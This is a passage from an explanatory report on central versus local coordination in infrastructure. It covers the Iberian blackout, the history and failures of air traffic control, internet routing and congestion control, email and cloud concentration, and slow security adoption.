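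Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnection, but voltage varies from place to place. Operators control voltage largely with reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so the equipment that absorbs any excess has to be nearby.

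Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reconstructs the sequence of events. Power had begun to swing between distant parts of the European grid, so the French and Spanish operators reduced exports and reconnected lines. This damped the swings but raised the voltage in Spain. Several renewable plants then reduced their output. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units at 100 MW absorbs only 10 at 50 MW, however high the voltage is.

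Generators began to disconnect to avoid damage from the high voltage. Each disconnection reduced absorption further and pushed the voltage higher. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, lists three waves of disconnections, of 355, 727 and 928 MW, within 21 seconds. The grids' emergency plans worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for low frequency. They cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand, which couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

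Some of the failures were central:

- Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little or no margin before generators could disconnect.
- Spain's government said that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had not scheduled enough plant the day before to control high voltage, as pv magazine reported in 2025.

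Other failures were local. Some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional generators did not meet their reactive power obligations. The renewable plants mostly followed the rules. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, pointed out that Spain had long required these plants to be able to control voltage but had never used the capability.

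This pattern fits the prediction for tightly coupled systems with complex interactions. The central operators did not foresee how their measures would combine with other conditions, and the local protective devices worked against one another. In *Iberian blackout*, the power engineer Bialek (2026) also blamed overlooked interactions between the power swings and voltage stability. One disaster is limited evidence, though. Europe had gone more than 20 years without a blackout this severe, which suggests that grids can combine central and local control fairly well.

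The experts' main remedies would make local equipment respond faster and give central operators more to check. They recommended that generators and reactors operate automatically, with generators adjusting to the voltage and reactors switching on without a person. They also recommended that grid operators verify generators' protection settings and see in real time how much reactive power is available. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes their finding that the grids would have fallen out of sync with the rest of Europe even with much more spinning machinery.

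Since March 2026, Spain has let renewable plants that pass technical tests control voltage by following real-time instructions from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. By October, 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts of capacity had qualified, according to Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026). In the meantime, Red Eléctrica kept more gas plants running to steady the grid. The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, cut the company's incentive payment for 2025 by 84% over its gas use and forecasting errors, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

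Restoring power also required both kinds of control. Local teams restarted parts of the grid from power stations that can start without outside electricity, while France and Morocco supplied power. Several local restarts failed, and those regions had to wait for their neighbours. González (2026) reported in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the CNMC judged the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the process and that some of the planned restart stations were unavailable.

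Enforcement has been much slower than the cascade. The experts had no mandate to assign blame, which is up to national authorities. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC, the regulator, had calculated its first fines by 3 December 2026, for minor violations. The regulator had classed three cases as very serious, including those against the utility Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and was leaving Red Eléctrica's until last.

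### Rooftop solar and batteries

The Iberian investigators had trouble finding out what small solar installations did that day. pv magazine reported that local network companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, which are mainly rooftop panels. Two makers of inverters, the electronics that connect panels to the grid, volunteered combined data, which showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage rose. Partly because of these disconnections, the power that local networks drew from the main grid rose by about 317 MW in the last minute before the cascade.

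A central operator can phone instructions to a large power station, but not to a million homes with solar panels. Paganini argued that rooftop solar and electric cars add too many variables for central dispatch to handle. He thought local management would be easier, partly because neighbourhood lines usually branch like a tree without forming loops. Better sensors and computers may let a central operator handle more devices, but it would still need the data, and rules for devices it doesn't own.

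Much of this coordination can be built into devices before they are installed. The Iberian experts recommended technical requirements that would keep small solar systems connected through brief periods of high voltage. An inverter that meets these requirements needs no instructions to stay connected during an emergency. They also recommended giving operators real-time data on small generators, down to individual local lines, because disconnecting a neighbourhood in an emergency can also disconnect its solar power.

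Batteries make it easier to balance a grid, which has had very little slack, because they can store surplus power and release it later. They can also respond to changes in frequency within seconds, without instructions from the centre, though someone still has to check that they do. Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3*, a draft reliability standard from September 2025, would have the Texas balancing authority check this centrally. Every month, it would calculate the average frequency response of each battery and conventional generator over the previous year.

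## How did air traffic come under central control?

Every machine on a power grid can measure the same frequency, but pilots have no such shared signal. The crew of a 1930s airliner flying in cloud couldn't detect another aircraft on the same route, so someone on the ground had to track both.

By the mid-1930s, Newark and Chicago were handling 50 to 60 take-offs and landings an hour at busy times. Airport controllers cleared pilots to land, but nobody coordinated flights between airports, and near misses became common. Some airlines, including TWA, United and American, agreed on safety procedures for the busiest routes. These agreements did not bind other operators, as the government historian Kraus explains in *Celebrating 75 Years of Federal Air Traffic Control*. The federal Bureau of Air Commerce therefore restricted instrument flying near the main routes, with exemptions for scheduled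 airlines and for aircraft with suitable radios.

The Bureau wanted to run control centres itself but lacked the money. Its director, Eugene Vidal, persuaded the airlines to start them and promised to take over within 120 days. American, Eastern, TWA and United opened the first centre at Newark on 1 December 1935, according to *We Guide You Home* (2017), a history by the controllers' union, NATCA. Centres in Chicago and Cleveland followed in 1936. The early controllers tracked flights by moving wooden markers on a table map every fifteen minutes. They couldn't speak to pilots directly, so they phoned the airlines' dispatchers, who radioed the instructions to pilots.

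The Bureau took over the airlines' centres on 6 July 1936, later than Vidal had promised. The centres had separated only airline traffic, but Earl Ward, the Bureau's traffic control supervisor, pointed out that any other aircraft could also endanger an airliner. From August, civil pilots who wanted to fly the airways on instruments needed an instrument rating, a two-way radio and a flight plan, requirements that few private pilots met.

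When the government took over air traffic control, the whole operation had three centres and fifteen employees, so administrative complexity can't explain the takeover. The airlines could make rules for each other but not for other aircraft, and one of those aircraft flying in cloud could hit an airliner and kill everyone on board.

### The Grand Canyon collision

Twenty years later, much of the airspace was still outside federal control. In clear weather, pilots relied on watching for other aircraft, a practice known as "see and be seen".

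On 30 June 1956, a TWA flight and a United flight left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and a controller refused because the United flight would be there. The crew then asked to fly at least 1,000 feet above the clouds. The controller agreed and told them about the United flight, but under the rules this clearance made the pilots responsible for avoiding other aircraft. The clouds were high enough that the TWA flight ended up at 21,000 feet anyway.

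By about 10:13, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from two airliners at the same altitude that expected to cross the same line at 10:31. Both were in uncontrolled airspace, where he had no duty to warn them, and he didn't. They collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. According to the FAA's case study, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, investigators pointed out that an aircraft on a steady collision course may not appear to move when seen from the other cockpit. Jets left pilots even less time to react, since two flying head-on at 500 miles an hour each cover the last mile between them in 3.6 seconds.

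The collision sped up a change already under way. Civil and military controllers used separate systems, and before the accident President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to plan a better one. Curtis recommended an independent agency in May 1957. *Air Law*, a law review note on the resulting legislation, also stresses two collisions between military and civilian aircraft in 1958. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August, and the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opened on 31 December, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

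Collisions continued after a single agency took charge. In December 1960, airliners from the same two companies collided over New York while both were under air traffic control, killing 134 people. The FAA attributes the later improvement to several measures, including control of all traffic above 18,000 feet and onboard collision-avoidance equipment.

### One flight through the system

For a flight from Atlanta to Newark, an airline dispatcher files a plan with the route, altitude, speed and departure time, and FAA computers send the details to the facilities along the way. Tower controllers in Atlanta direct the aircraft on the ground and clear it for take-off. Approach controllers guide it for roughly the first 40 miles. It then passes through airspace run by regional centres in Atlanta, Washington and New York, before approach and tower controllers bring it into Newark.

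Each regional centre divides its airspace into sectors, each handled by a controller or a small team. As an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the controller offers it to the next sector's controller, who accepts it on screen. The first controller then gives the pilot a new radio frequency. The aircraft may not cross the boundary until the next controller has accepted it, so somebody is always responsible for it. At cruising height, controllers normally keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

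No single controller directs a flight from start to finish. The arrangement resembles Simon's nearly decomposable systems, because most conflicts arise between aircraft in the same sector and controllers only have to coordinate with each other at sector boundaries. Only the FAA controls live operations in this airspace, but it divides the work among thousands of people. Pilots also keep some authority, since American rules let them depart from any instruction as far as an emergency requires.

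Sector controllers can't solve a shortage that affects the whole country. If fog halves the number of landings at Newark, aircraft from fifty cities may arrive to find no room. Traffic flow management is meant to prevent this. AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide for private pilots, describes it as balancing demand with capacity. Staff at the regional centres share this work with a national Command Center, which can hold flights at their departure airports, where waiting is safer and cheaper than circling near Newark.

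### Who gets the landing slots?

In a ground delay program, the Command Center limits arrivals at a crowded airport. Its software creates landing slots to match the reduced capacity and assigns flights to them in order, adding delay until demand fits capacity, according to *Ground Delay Program*, a guide from the National Business Aviation Association. Each flight then gets a take-off time that should bring it to the airport for its slot. The FAA also uses this method for crowded areas of sky, such as when thunderstorms block part of a route.

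In the 1990s, the FAA and the airlines added collaborative decision-making, in which the centre rations landing slots and each airline chooses which of its flights use them. Suppose five flights are due at an airport five minutes apart, three from airline A and two from airline B, and fog cuts the airport to one landing every ten minutes. The centre divides the slots between the airlines, and airline A decides which of its three flights uses its first slot.

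| Flight | Scheduled landing | Slot from the centre | If A swaps A2 and A3 | If B cancels B1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| B1 | 9:05 | 9:10 | 9:10 | Cancelled |
| A2 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:40 | 9:10 |
| B2 | 9:15 | 9:30 | 9:30 | 9:20 |
| A3 | 9:20 | 9:40 | 9:20 | 9:30 |

A3 might be carrying eighty passengers with tight connections, while A2 has almost none. Airline A can swap their slots, so that A3 lands on time and A2 is 30 minutes late instead of 10. The airline's total delay is still 30 minutes, and B's flights aren't affected. The centre doesn't need to know anything about the passengers.

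The last column shows what happens if B cancels B1 instead. B2 isn't due until 9:15, so it can't use the empty 9:10 slot. The software moves A2 into that slot and gives A2's old slot to B2, which lets A3 move up as well. B gains ten minutes for its remaining flight by reporting the cancellation. This reform was important because airlines had previously risked losing their slots when they reported delays and cancellations, which gave them good reason not to report them.

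The operations researchers Fearing and Barnhart say the FAA acts here as a mediator, leaving as many decisions as possible to the airlines, and they judge the approach highly successful in practice. It uses dispersed knowledge much as Hayek recommended, but without prices. The FAA still decides the number of slots, and airlines with more scheduled flights get more of them.

### The nationwide grounding of November 2026

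The Command Center can also order a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off until further notice. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the country, and flights didn't resume until 8:15 p.m. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that it was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

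A flood of data disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the 22 regional centres. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the FAA's figure of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The FAA found excess traffic from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris was installing a router. The network stabilized when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

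Accounts of the cause still differ:

- FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), he said this set off a cascade on a backup copper line.
- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the contractor had configured the router wrongly, according to the Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).
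- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Before L3Harris gave this explanation, the router's manufacturer had said that its device worked as the installer configured it, as Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported.

The regional centres have separate staff and airspace, but they depend on one network, which L3Harris owns and operates, so they were more tightly coupled than they appeared. If Bedford is right about the backup line, the outage also supports Dulac and colleagues' view that redundancy can add dangerous complexity.

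About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Some radar and radio channels still worked, so controllers could keep tracking and talking to aircraft. Central authority also helped, because one order kept thousands more flights from adding to their workload. But the stop was very disruptive. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the stop didn't directly cause every cancellation.

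Contractors' mistakes had disrupted flights before. In January 2023, contract workers deleted critical files from the system that sends safety notices to pilots, which led to the previous nationwide stop. In 2009, a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and started an outage that delayed 820 flights. Duffy told senators that the FAA needed to supervise its contractors more strictly.

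### Europe's many providers

Europe still has around forty national air traffic control providers rather than a single agency. Their controllers hand flights to colleagues across a border much as they do between sectors. Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organization in Brussels, acts as the shared Network Manager. It receives and checks flight plans, distributes them to the centres along the route, and assigns take-off slots when too many flights are planned through the same airspace. The national providers decide how many flights they can handle. Eurocontrol also bills airlines for using the airspace and passes the money to the states.

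Air traffic therefore doesn't need a single operator, even over a crowded continent, but it does seem to need someone to match demand with capacity across the whole network. Europe centralized that function and left air traffic control to national providers. Joint comparisons by Eurocontrol and the FAA have found that the American system costs less per flight hour, though wages and traffic patterns also differ. The European Union has tried since 2004 to reorganize airspace across national borders, with limited success. States have sovereignty over their airspace, and many are reluctant to give up control or jobs.

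### When the cockpit and the controller disagree

Airliners also carry equipment that coordinates directly with other aircraft. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required large passenger aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses a series of replies to estimate how soon the aircraft will be closest to each other. At cruising height, it typically alerts the crew about 45 seconds before that point, and about ten seconds after the alert it can instruct them to climb or descend.

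Two aircraft on a collision course may still collide if both climb. The first collision-avoidance unit to choose a direction sends its choice to the other, which chooses the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This works without a controller, but it relies on centrally set rules and unique addresses. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, allocates blocks of addresses to countries, which assign them to individual aircraft.

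On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller managing that airspace from Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb, while the DHL crew's TCAS instructed them to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his order, and the DHL crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions. All 71 people on board died, many of them children.

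Controllers at Karlsruhe in Germany had seen the danger and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through because the phone system was under maintenance. German investigators also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so crews could not be sure whether to obey the equipment or the controller. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict, but ICAO hadn't yet settled the matter.

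In 2003 ICAO clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its crew reports a TCAS instruction. The controller's radar picture is wider but slightly out of date, and it doesn't show which maneuvers the two aircraft's TCAS units have coordinated. As with a grid's governors, the fastest decisions are local and follow preset rules. The Überlingen collision showed that those rules must also specify which instruction takes priority when local and central ones conflict.

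### Free flight

In 1995 a task force of RTCA, an American aviation advisory body, proposed "free flight", under which crews would choose their own path and speed in real time. Controllers would step in only for reasons such as keeping aircraft apart or preventing overcrowding at airports. Each aircraft would have a small protected zone around it inside a larger alert zone, and crews could manoeuvre freely until their alert zone touched another aircraft's.

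Some researchers wanted to go further and let crews keep their own aircraft apart. Jacco Hoekstra and his colleagues at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR tested this in a flight simulator. Pilots used a display that predicted conflicts and suggested how to avoid them, and they coped with traffic up to three times as dense as the average over western Europe at the time. This counts against the idea that cruising aircraft need a controller, though a simulator can't reproduce every equipment failure or misunderstanding.

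The FAA's Free Flight program, which began in 1998, mostly gave controllers better tools for predicting conflicts and scheduling arrivals, though it also expanded collaborative decision-making. Making pilots responsible for separation would have required nearly every aircraft to broadcast its position, which the United States did not require in most of its controlled airspace until 2020. Regulators would also have had to decide who was responsible when equipped and unequipped aircraft met. Free flight's gains were also limited because it adds no runways. Airlines did get more freedom to plan their routes. In much of Europe's upper airspace, they can now choose a direct path between fixed entry and exit points, but controllers still separate the aircraft.

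Many private pilots already fly without a controller in light traffic and good weather. In level flight well above the ground, American rules put eastbound and westbound visual flights at different altitudes, which reduces head-on encounters. Only about a tenth of the roughly 5,000 public airports in the United States have a control tower. At the others, pilots announce their positions on a shared radio frequency and fit themselves into a standard pattern around the runway.

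### Drones

Drones could eventually make far more flights than human controllers can handle one by one. NASA and the FAA therefore designed a federation for low-altitude traffic, in which competing service suppliers coordinate flights under common rules. When an operator plans a delivery, its supplier uses a shared discovery service to find which other suppliers have flights in the same area. It then gets the details directly from those suppliers and changes the plan if it would overlap with another flight. The discovery service only needs to record which suppliers have flights in each area, and several organizations can run synchronized copies of it.

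The rules have changed more slowly than the design. The FAA's main rules for small drones, from 2016, normally require pilots to keep the drone in sight and below 400 feet. Near many airports, pilots also need permission, often available within seconds through FAA-approved private companies. In 2024 the FAA let commercial operators in the Dallas area fly without visual observers while sharing flight plans through this kind of federation. Its August 2025 proposal for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight called for certified data services to help keep drones apart.

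European Union rules that took effect in 2023 let states set aside "U-space" areas, where drone operators must use certified service providers. The providers can compete for customers, but a state may appoint a single supplier of the common information they all need.

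## How far has the internet stayed decentralized?

Europe's air traffic control is split among about forty providers, but it still has a network manager that matches flights to available capacity. The internet consists of more than 70,000 networks, run by phone companies, universities, banks and others, that pass data to one another, and nobody plans routes or rations capacity for all of them.

Data travels in packets, small blocks that each carry the address of their destination. Machines called routers read the address and send the packet one step closer, much as Baran proposed. Each network's owner decides which way packets go inside it, but owners need a way to tell each other which addresses their networks can reach.

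### How networks learn routes

They do this with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Suppose a university has a block of 256 addresses and buys its connection from a regional provider, which buys its own from an international carrier. News of the block spreads like this:

1. The university announces the block to the regional provider, with the path "University".
2. The regional provider adds itself to the front and announces "Regional, University" to the carrier.
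3. The carrier announces "Carrier, Regional, University" to its other neighbours.

Packets for the university then follow the path in that order. (Real paths list networks by number.) If the announcement came back to the regional provider, the provider would ignore the route because it is already in the path, which keeps packets from looping.

A network that receives several routes to the same block of addresses chooses among them by its own policy. It usually prefers to send traffic through a customer, who pays for it, and avoids sending it through a provider, who charges for it. Path length often comes second. Networks also choose which routes to pass on. If the university had two carriers, it wouldn't announce one carrier's routes to the other, because it would then have to carry traffic between them without being paid.

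No one computes all the internet's routes centrally, partly because no one has the information. Each network receives only the routes its neighbours choose to announce, and many of the preferences behind those routes come from confidential contracts. Rival companies would also have to accept a central computer's choices. But with local decisions, routes can be longer than necessary and may take minutes to settle after a failure.

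Networks using BGP also take each other's announcements on trust. In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom complied by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own, and its provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement to the rest of the world. Much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours, until YouTube announced competing routes and the provider withdrew the false ones.

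### Sharing a link without a controller

A computer can know a route without knowing how fast it can send. Most senders rely on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive and the sender repeats any that go missing. In October 1986, this repeated sending nearly halted parts of the internet, in what engineers call congestion collapse. The data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers had responded to delays by sending packets again, so the queues filled with copies and even less new data got through.

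In 1988, Van Jacobson of the laboratory and Michael Karels of the university published a remedy that changed only the senders' software. A sender treats a lost packet as a sign that some link on the route is full. It raises its rate by a fixed amount each round trip while packets keep arriving (additive increase) and halves it when one is lost (multiplicative decrease).

This rule also pushes senders towards equal shares. Suppose two senders start with 8 and 2 units on a link that can carry 10.

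| Step | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link is full and drops packets | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Both halve their rates | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both add 2.5, and the link is full again | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Both halve their rates | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Both add 2.5, and the link is full again | 5.75 | 4.25 | 1.5 |

Halving both rates also halves the gap between them, and adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. After ten halvings the gap is below 0.01 units, although neither sender detects the other. The gap shrinks because the senders lower their rates by halving but raise them by adding. If they raised them by doubling, 4 and 1 would go back to 8 and 2.

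Real senders don't all lose packets at the same moment, and a sender with a longer round trip speeds up more slowly, so it gets a smaller share of the bandwidth. A program can also take more than its share by opening several connections. The method relies on most senders following the rule, and most do, because it comes with their operating systems.

Jacobson and Karels's rule resembles Hayek's account of prices, and Paganini describes models from the late 1990s that treat congestion as a price. He says the method suits the internet better than a power grid because routers can queue packets while senders adjust, whereas a grid can store almost no surplus power. In the core of the network, where there is less room for queues, providers keep spare capacity and often plan their own traffic centrally. He adds that cheap optical fibre has done more to keep traffic moving than clever methods of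 sharing capacity.

### From one backbone to many

The internet once had something like a centre. From the mid-1980s, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a backbone called NSFNET that linked regional and university networks. NSFNET's rules excluded most commercial traffic unrelated to research or education, so companies built their own backbones and places to exchange traffic between them. NSF shut down the NSFNET backbone in April 1995. Regional networks then bought connections from commercial carriers, and NSF sponsored several exchange points where the carriers could meet.

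The protocols made this possible. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) notes that TCP and the Internet Protocol were already the foundation of global networking by then. An older routing protocol had worked only when networks formed a tree, in practice around a single backbone, whereas the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) could handle several competing backbones.

The internet has since grown from millions of users to billions without another central backbone, which is strong evidence that growth alone doesn't force live operation under a single operator. It did need public money to reach that point, and it still relies on registries to assign each network a unique number and a unique block of addresses.

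### Email

Anyone may run a mail server, but fewer organizations now do. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, used public records to find where the million most popular domains receive mail. Of the domains that accept mail, 44.6% ran their own servers in 2016, and 22.4% did in July 2026. Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains that accept it and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next largest provider he could name had 1.9%. These figures count domains rather than messages, and they may overstate self-hosting because some customers of outside filtering services look in the records as if they run their own servers.

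Spam is part of the reason. To show that their mail is genuine, domain owners can list the servers allowed to send it (SPF), sign each message (DKIM) and tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks (DMARC). Google and Yahoo tightened their requirements for bulk senders in 2024. Free software handles all three measures, so they aren't the main obstacle for a small operator.

APNIC's *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024) describes a bigger problem: a filter may reject a server's mail because other customers in the same range of addresses have sent spam. The server's owner may never learn the reason, and the large providers have no clear appeal procedure. One reader commented that his company's address was clean, but a blocklist covered the whole range of about 8,000 addresses it belonged to at a New Zealand provider. Some engineers reply that people who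 can't solve such problems lack the skills to run a mail server. They may be right about many cases, but a large provider can spread the cost of those skills over millions of mailboxes.

Large providers also have more bargaining power. If a small server blocks Gmail, its own users lose much of their mail, but Gmail's users will hardly notice if Gmail blocks the small server. A company that owns its domain can change its mail provider by editing a few records, but it can't change its customers' providers, so its mail still has to get through Google's and Microsoft's filters. Email fits the prediction that enforcement shifts to large parties as fraud grows. But spam explains only part of the move away from private servers, since Google and Microsoft also sell email together with calendars and document software.

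### Why open standards weren't enough

Nottingham argues that open standards may be necessary to avoid centralization but are not sufficient. Federation lets people choose among compatible providers and should make it easier to leave a bad one. But it doesn't remove the economies of scale that favour a large provider, and it can't force that provider to cooperate with small ones.

The email figures support him on both points. The open protocol didn't prevent concentration, but it has limited the consequences, because customers of small and large providers can still write to each other. People who leave a closed messaging service usually lose contact with everyone who stays.

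Nottingham recommends that standards bodies focus on making it easy to switch providers, partly by writing standards complete enough that nobody needs a company's proprietary additions. He also wants them to limit what intermediaries can see and do. Legal requirements to interoperate seem more promising to him than voluntary standards, but lawmakers may impose rules that conflict with how the internet works.

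### Cloud hosting and content delivery

Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61% was slightly below the 63% of a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). Total spending had grown by 55%, and newer sellers of computing power such as SpaceX and Anthropic had entered the top ten. The market is concentrated, but other companies can still enter it. Individual customers may be less free to switch providers, because moving software built around one company's databases can take months.

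Content delivery looks more concentrated. Cloudflare, the best-known provider, runs machines that stand between a website and its visitors, where they store copies of pages and block attacks. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) found it on 23.9% of all websites in July, which was 83.9% of the market for this kind of service. Among the million most popular domains, *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) traced 40.0% of the address records it could match to an owner to Cloudflare, and 16.9% to Amazon. (A site with several addresses counts several times in those figures.)

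Two outages in the autumn of 2025 showed how much depends on these companies. The first began at AWS late on 19 October, Pacific time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program writes plans for directing traffic, and three independent copies of another program carry them out, so that updates continue if one copy fails. One copy ran very late and replaced a new plan with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old plan because it was out of date. This left the database's main address in northern Virginia pointing to no servers, and the software couldn't repair it.

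Engineers restored the address records in under three hours, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before they finished, and it queued more attempts. AWS called this "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles what happened to TCP in 1986. Engineers ended it by restricting new work and restarting machines. Full recovery took about fourteen and a half hours from the first failure. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was among the services that stopped working for hours.

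On 18 November, Cloudflare had what it described as its worst outage since 2019. It sends every machine in its network a file that helps to recognize bots, and it replaces the file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to a database's permissions added duplicate entries to the file, which pushed it past a limit of 200 and crashed the software. For a while the database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Meanwhile, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because its login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed, which made it harder for them to switch away from Cloudflare.

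Other networks could still exchange traffic during both failures. The damage was wide because of the shared software and controls that Nottingham had warned about. AWS had duplicated its equipment and Cloudflare's machines were spread around the world, but this didn't protect either company from its own automated updates.

Large providers may still be more reliable than decentralized services. Nottingham accepts that services with professional administrators often have better security and availability, and that decentralized systems can be slower to react to a problem that affects everyone. If a thousand websites run their own servers, and each is down for ten hours a year at random times, they lose 10,000 hours of service in total, with about one site down at any moment. If they all move to a host that fails for three hours a year, the total falls to 3,000 hours, but all thousand sites go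 down together. Each owner has good reason to move, but society may be worse off if the sites are, for example, pharmacies that could have covered for one another. An owner can reduce this risk by paying for a second host, but most of the benefit of staying up when others fail may go to the public rather than the owner.

### Adding security later

The internet's early users were mostly academics who trusted each other, so its designers gave security a low priority. Bucknall and colleagues trace how long it has taken to add security since then. The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages unencrypted, which lets anyone along the route read or alter them. Engineers standardized an encrypted version, HTTPS, in 2000, yet half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017. The technology worked, but a site needed a certificate, which cost money and was notoriously hard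 to install.

Three changes finally sped up the adoption of HTTPS. A service called Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easier to get, the American government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016, and browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites. Chrome, Google's browser, started labelling them "Not Secure" in 2018, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). By 2020, 95 to 99% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. The changes came too close together for anyone to say which mattered most. Still, a few browser makers could pressure every site owner at once, so concentration in one part of the web helped make the rest safer.

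Pressure from large companies gets others to do only what those companies require. Google and Yahoo's 2024 rules led many domains to publish a DMARC record, but Berezin found that only 46.9% of domains with a record use it to ask receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that fails the checks. Most of the rest met the requirement with a record that does nothing to stop forgeries.

IPv6, the current version of the Internet Protocol, ran into a similar problem, although it was designed more to relieve a shortage of addresses than to improve security. It dates from 1998 and doesn't work directly with the older IPv4, so a network that adopts it early must keep supporting both. The share of Google's users on IPv6 first reached 50% in March 2026 and then slipped back to between 45 and 50%, according to TechSpot. No one has the authority to switch the whole internet to a new protocol at once. ARPANET,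 the American defence department's research network, was much smaller and made such a change in a day. On 1 January 1983, it permanently disabled its old protocol, and every computer on it had to use TCP/IP.

Engineers designed the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) for BGP. It lets the holder of an address block publish a signed statement of which network may announce the block. Networks that check these statements could have rejected Pakistan Telecom's announcement in 2008. According to Bucknall and colleagues, RPKI has only recently reached about half of its potential coverage. It verifies only the network where a route originates, not the rest of the path. It also adds a little centralization, because the regional registries that hand out addresses vouch for the signatures. A registry that made a false entry, by mistake or under a court order, could cause other networks to reject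 a genuine route.

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. Domain owners gain little by signing their records if few people check the signatures, and people have little reason to check them while so few domains sign.

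## Why does the domain name system have one root?

The domain name system (DNS) replaced a much more centralized arrangement. In the 1970s, a single text file, HOSTS.TXT, listed the name and address of every computer on the ARPANET. The Network Information Center (NIC) at SRI, a California research institute, maintained the file. According to O'Reilly's *The History of the Domain Name System*, administrators emailed their changes to the NIC, which issued a new version once or twice a week for everyone to download.

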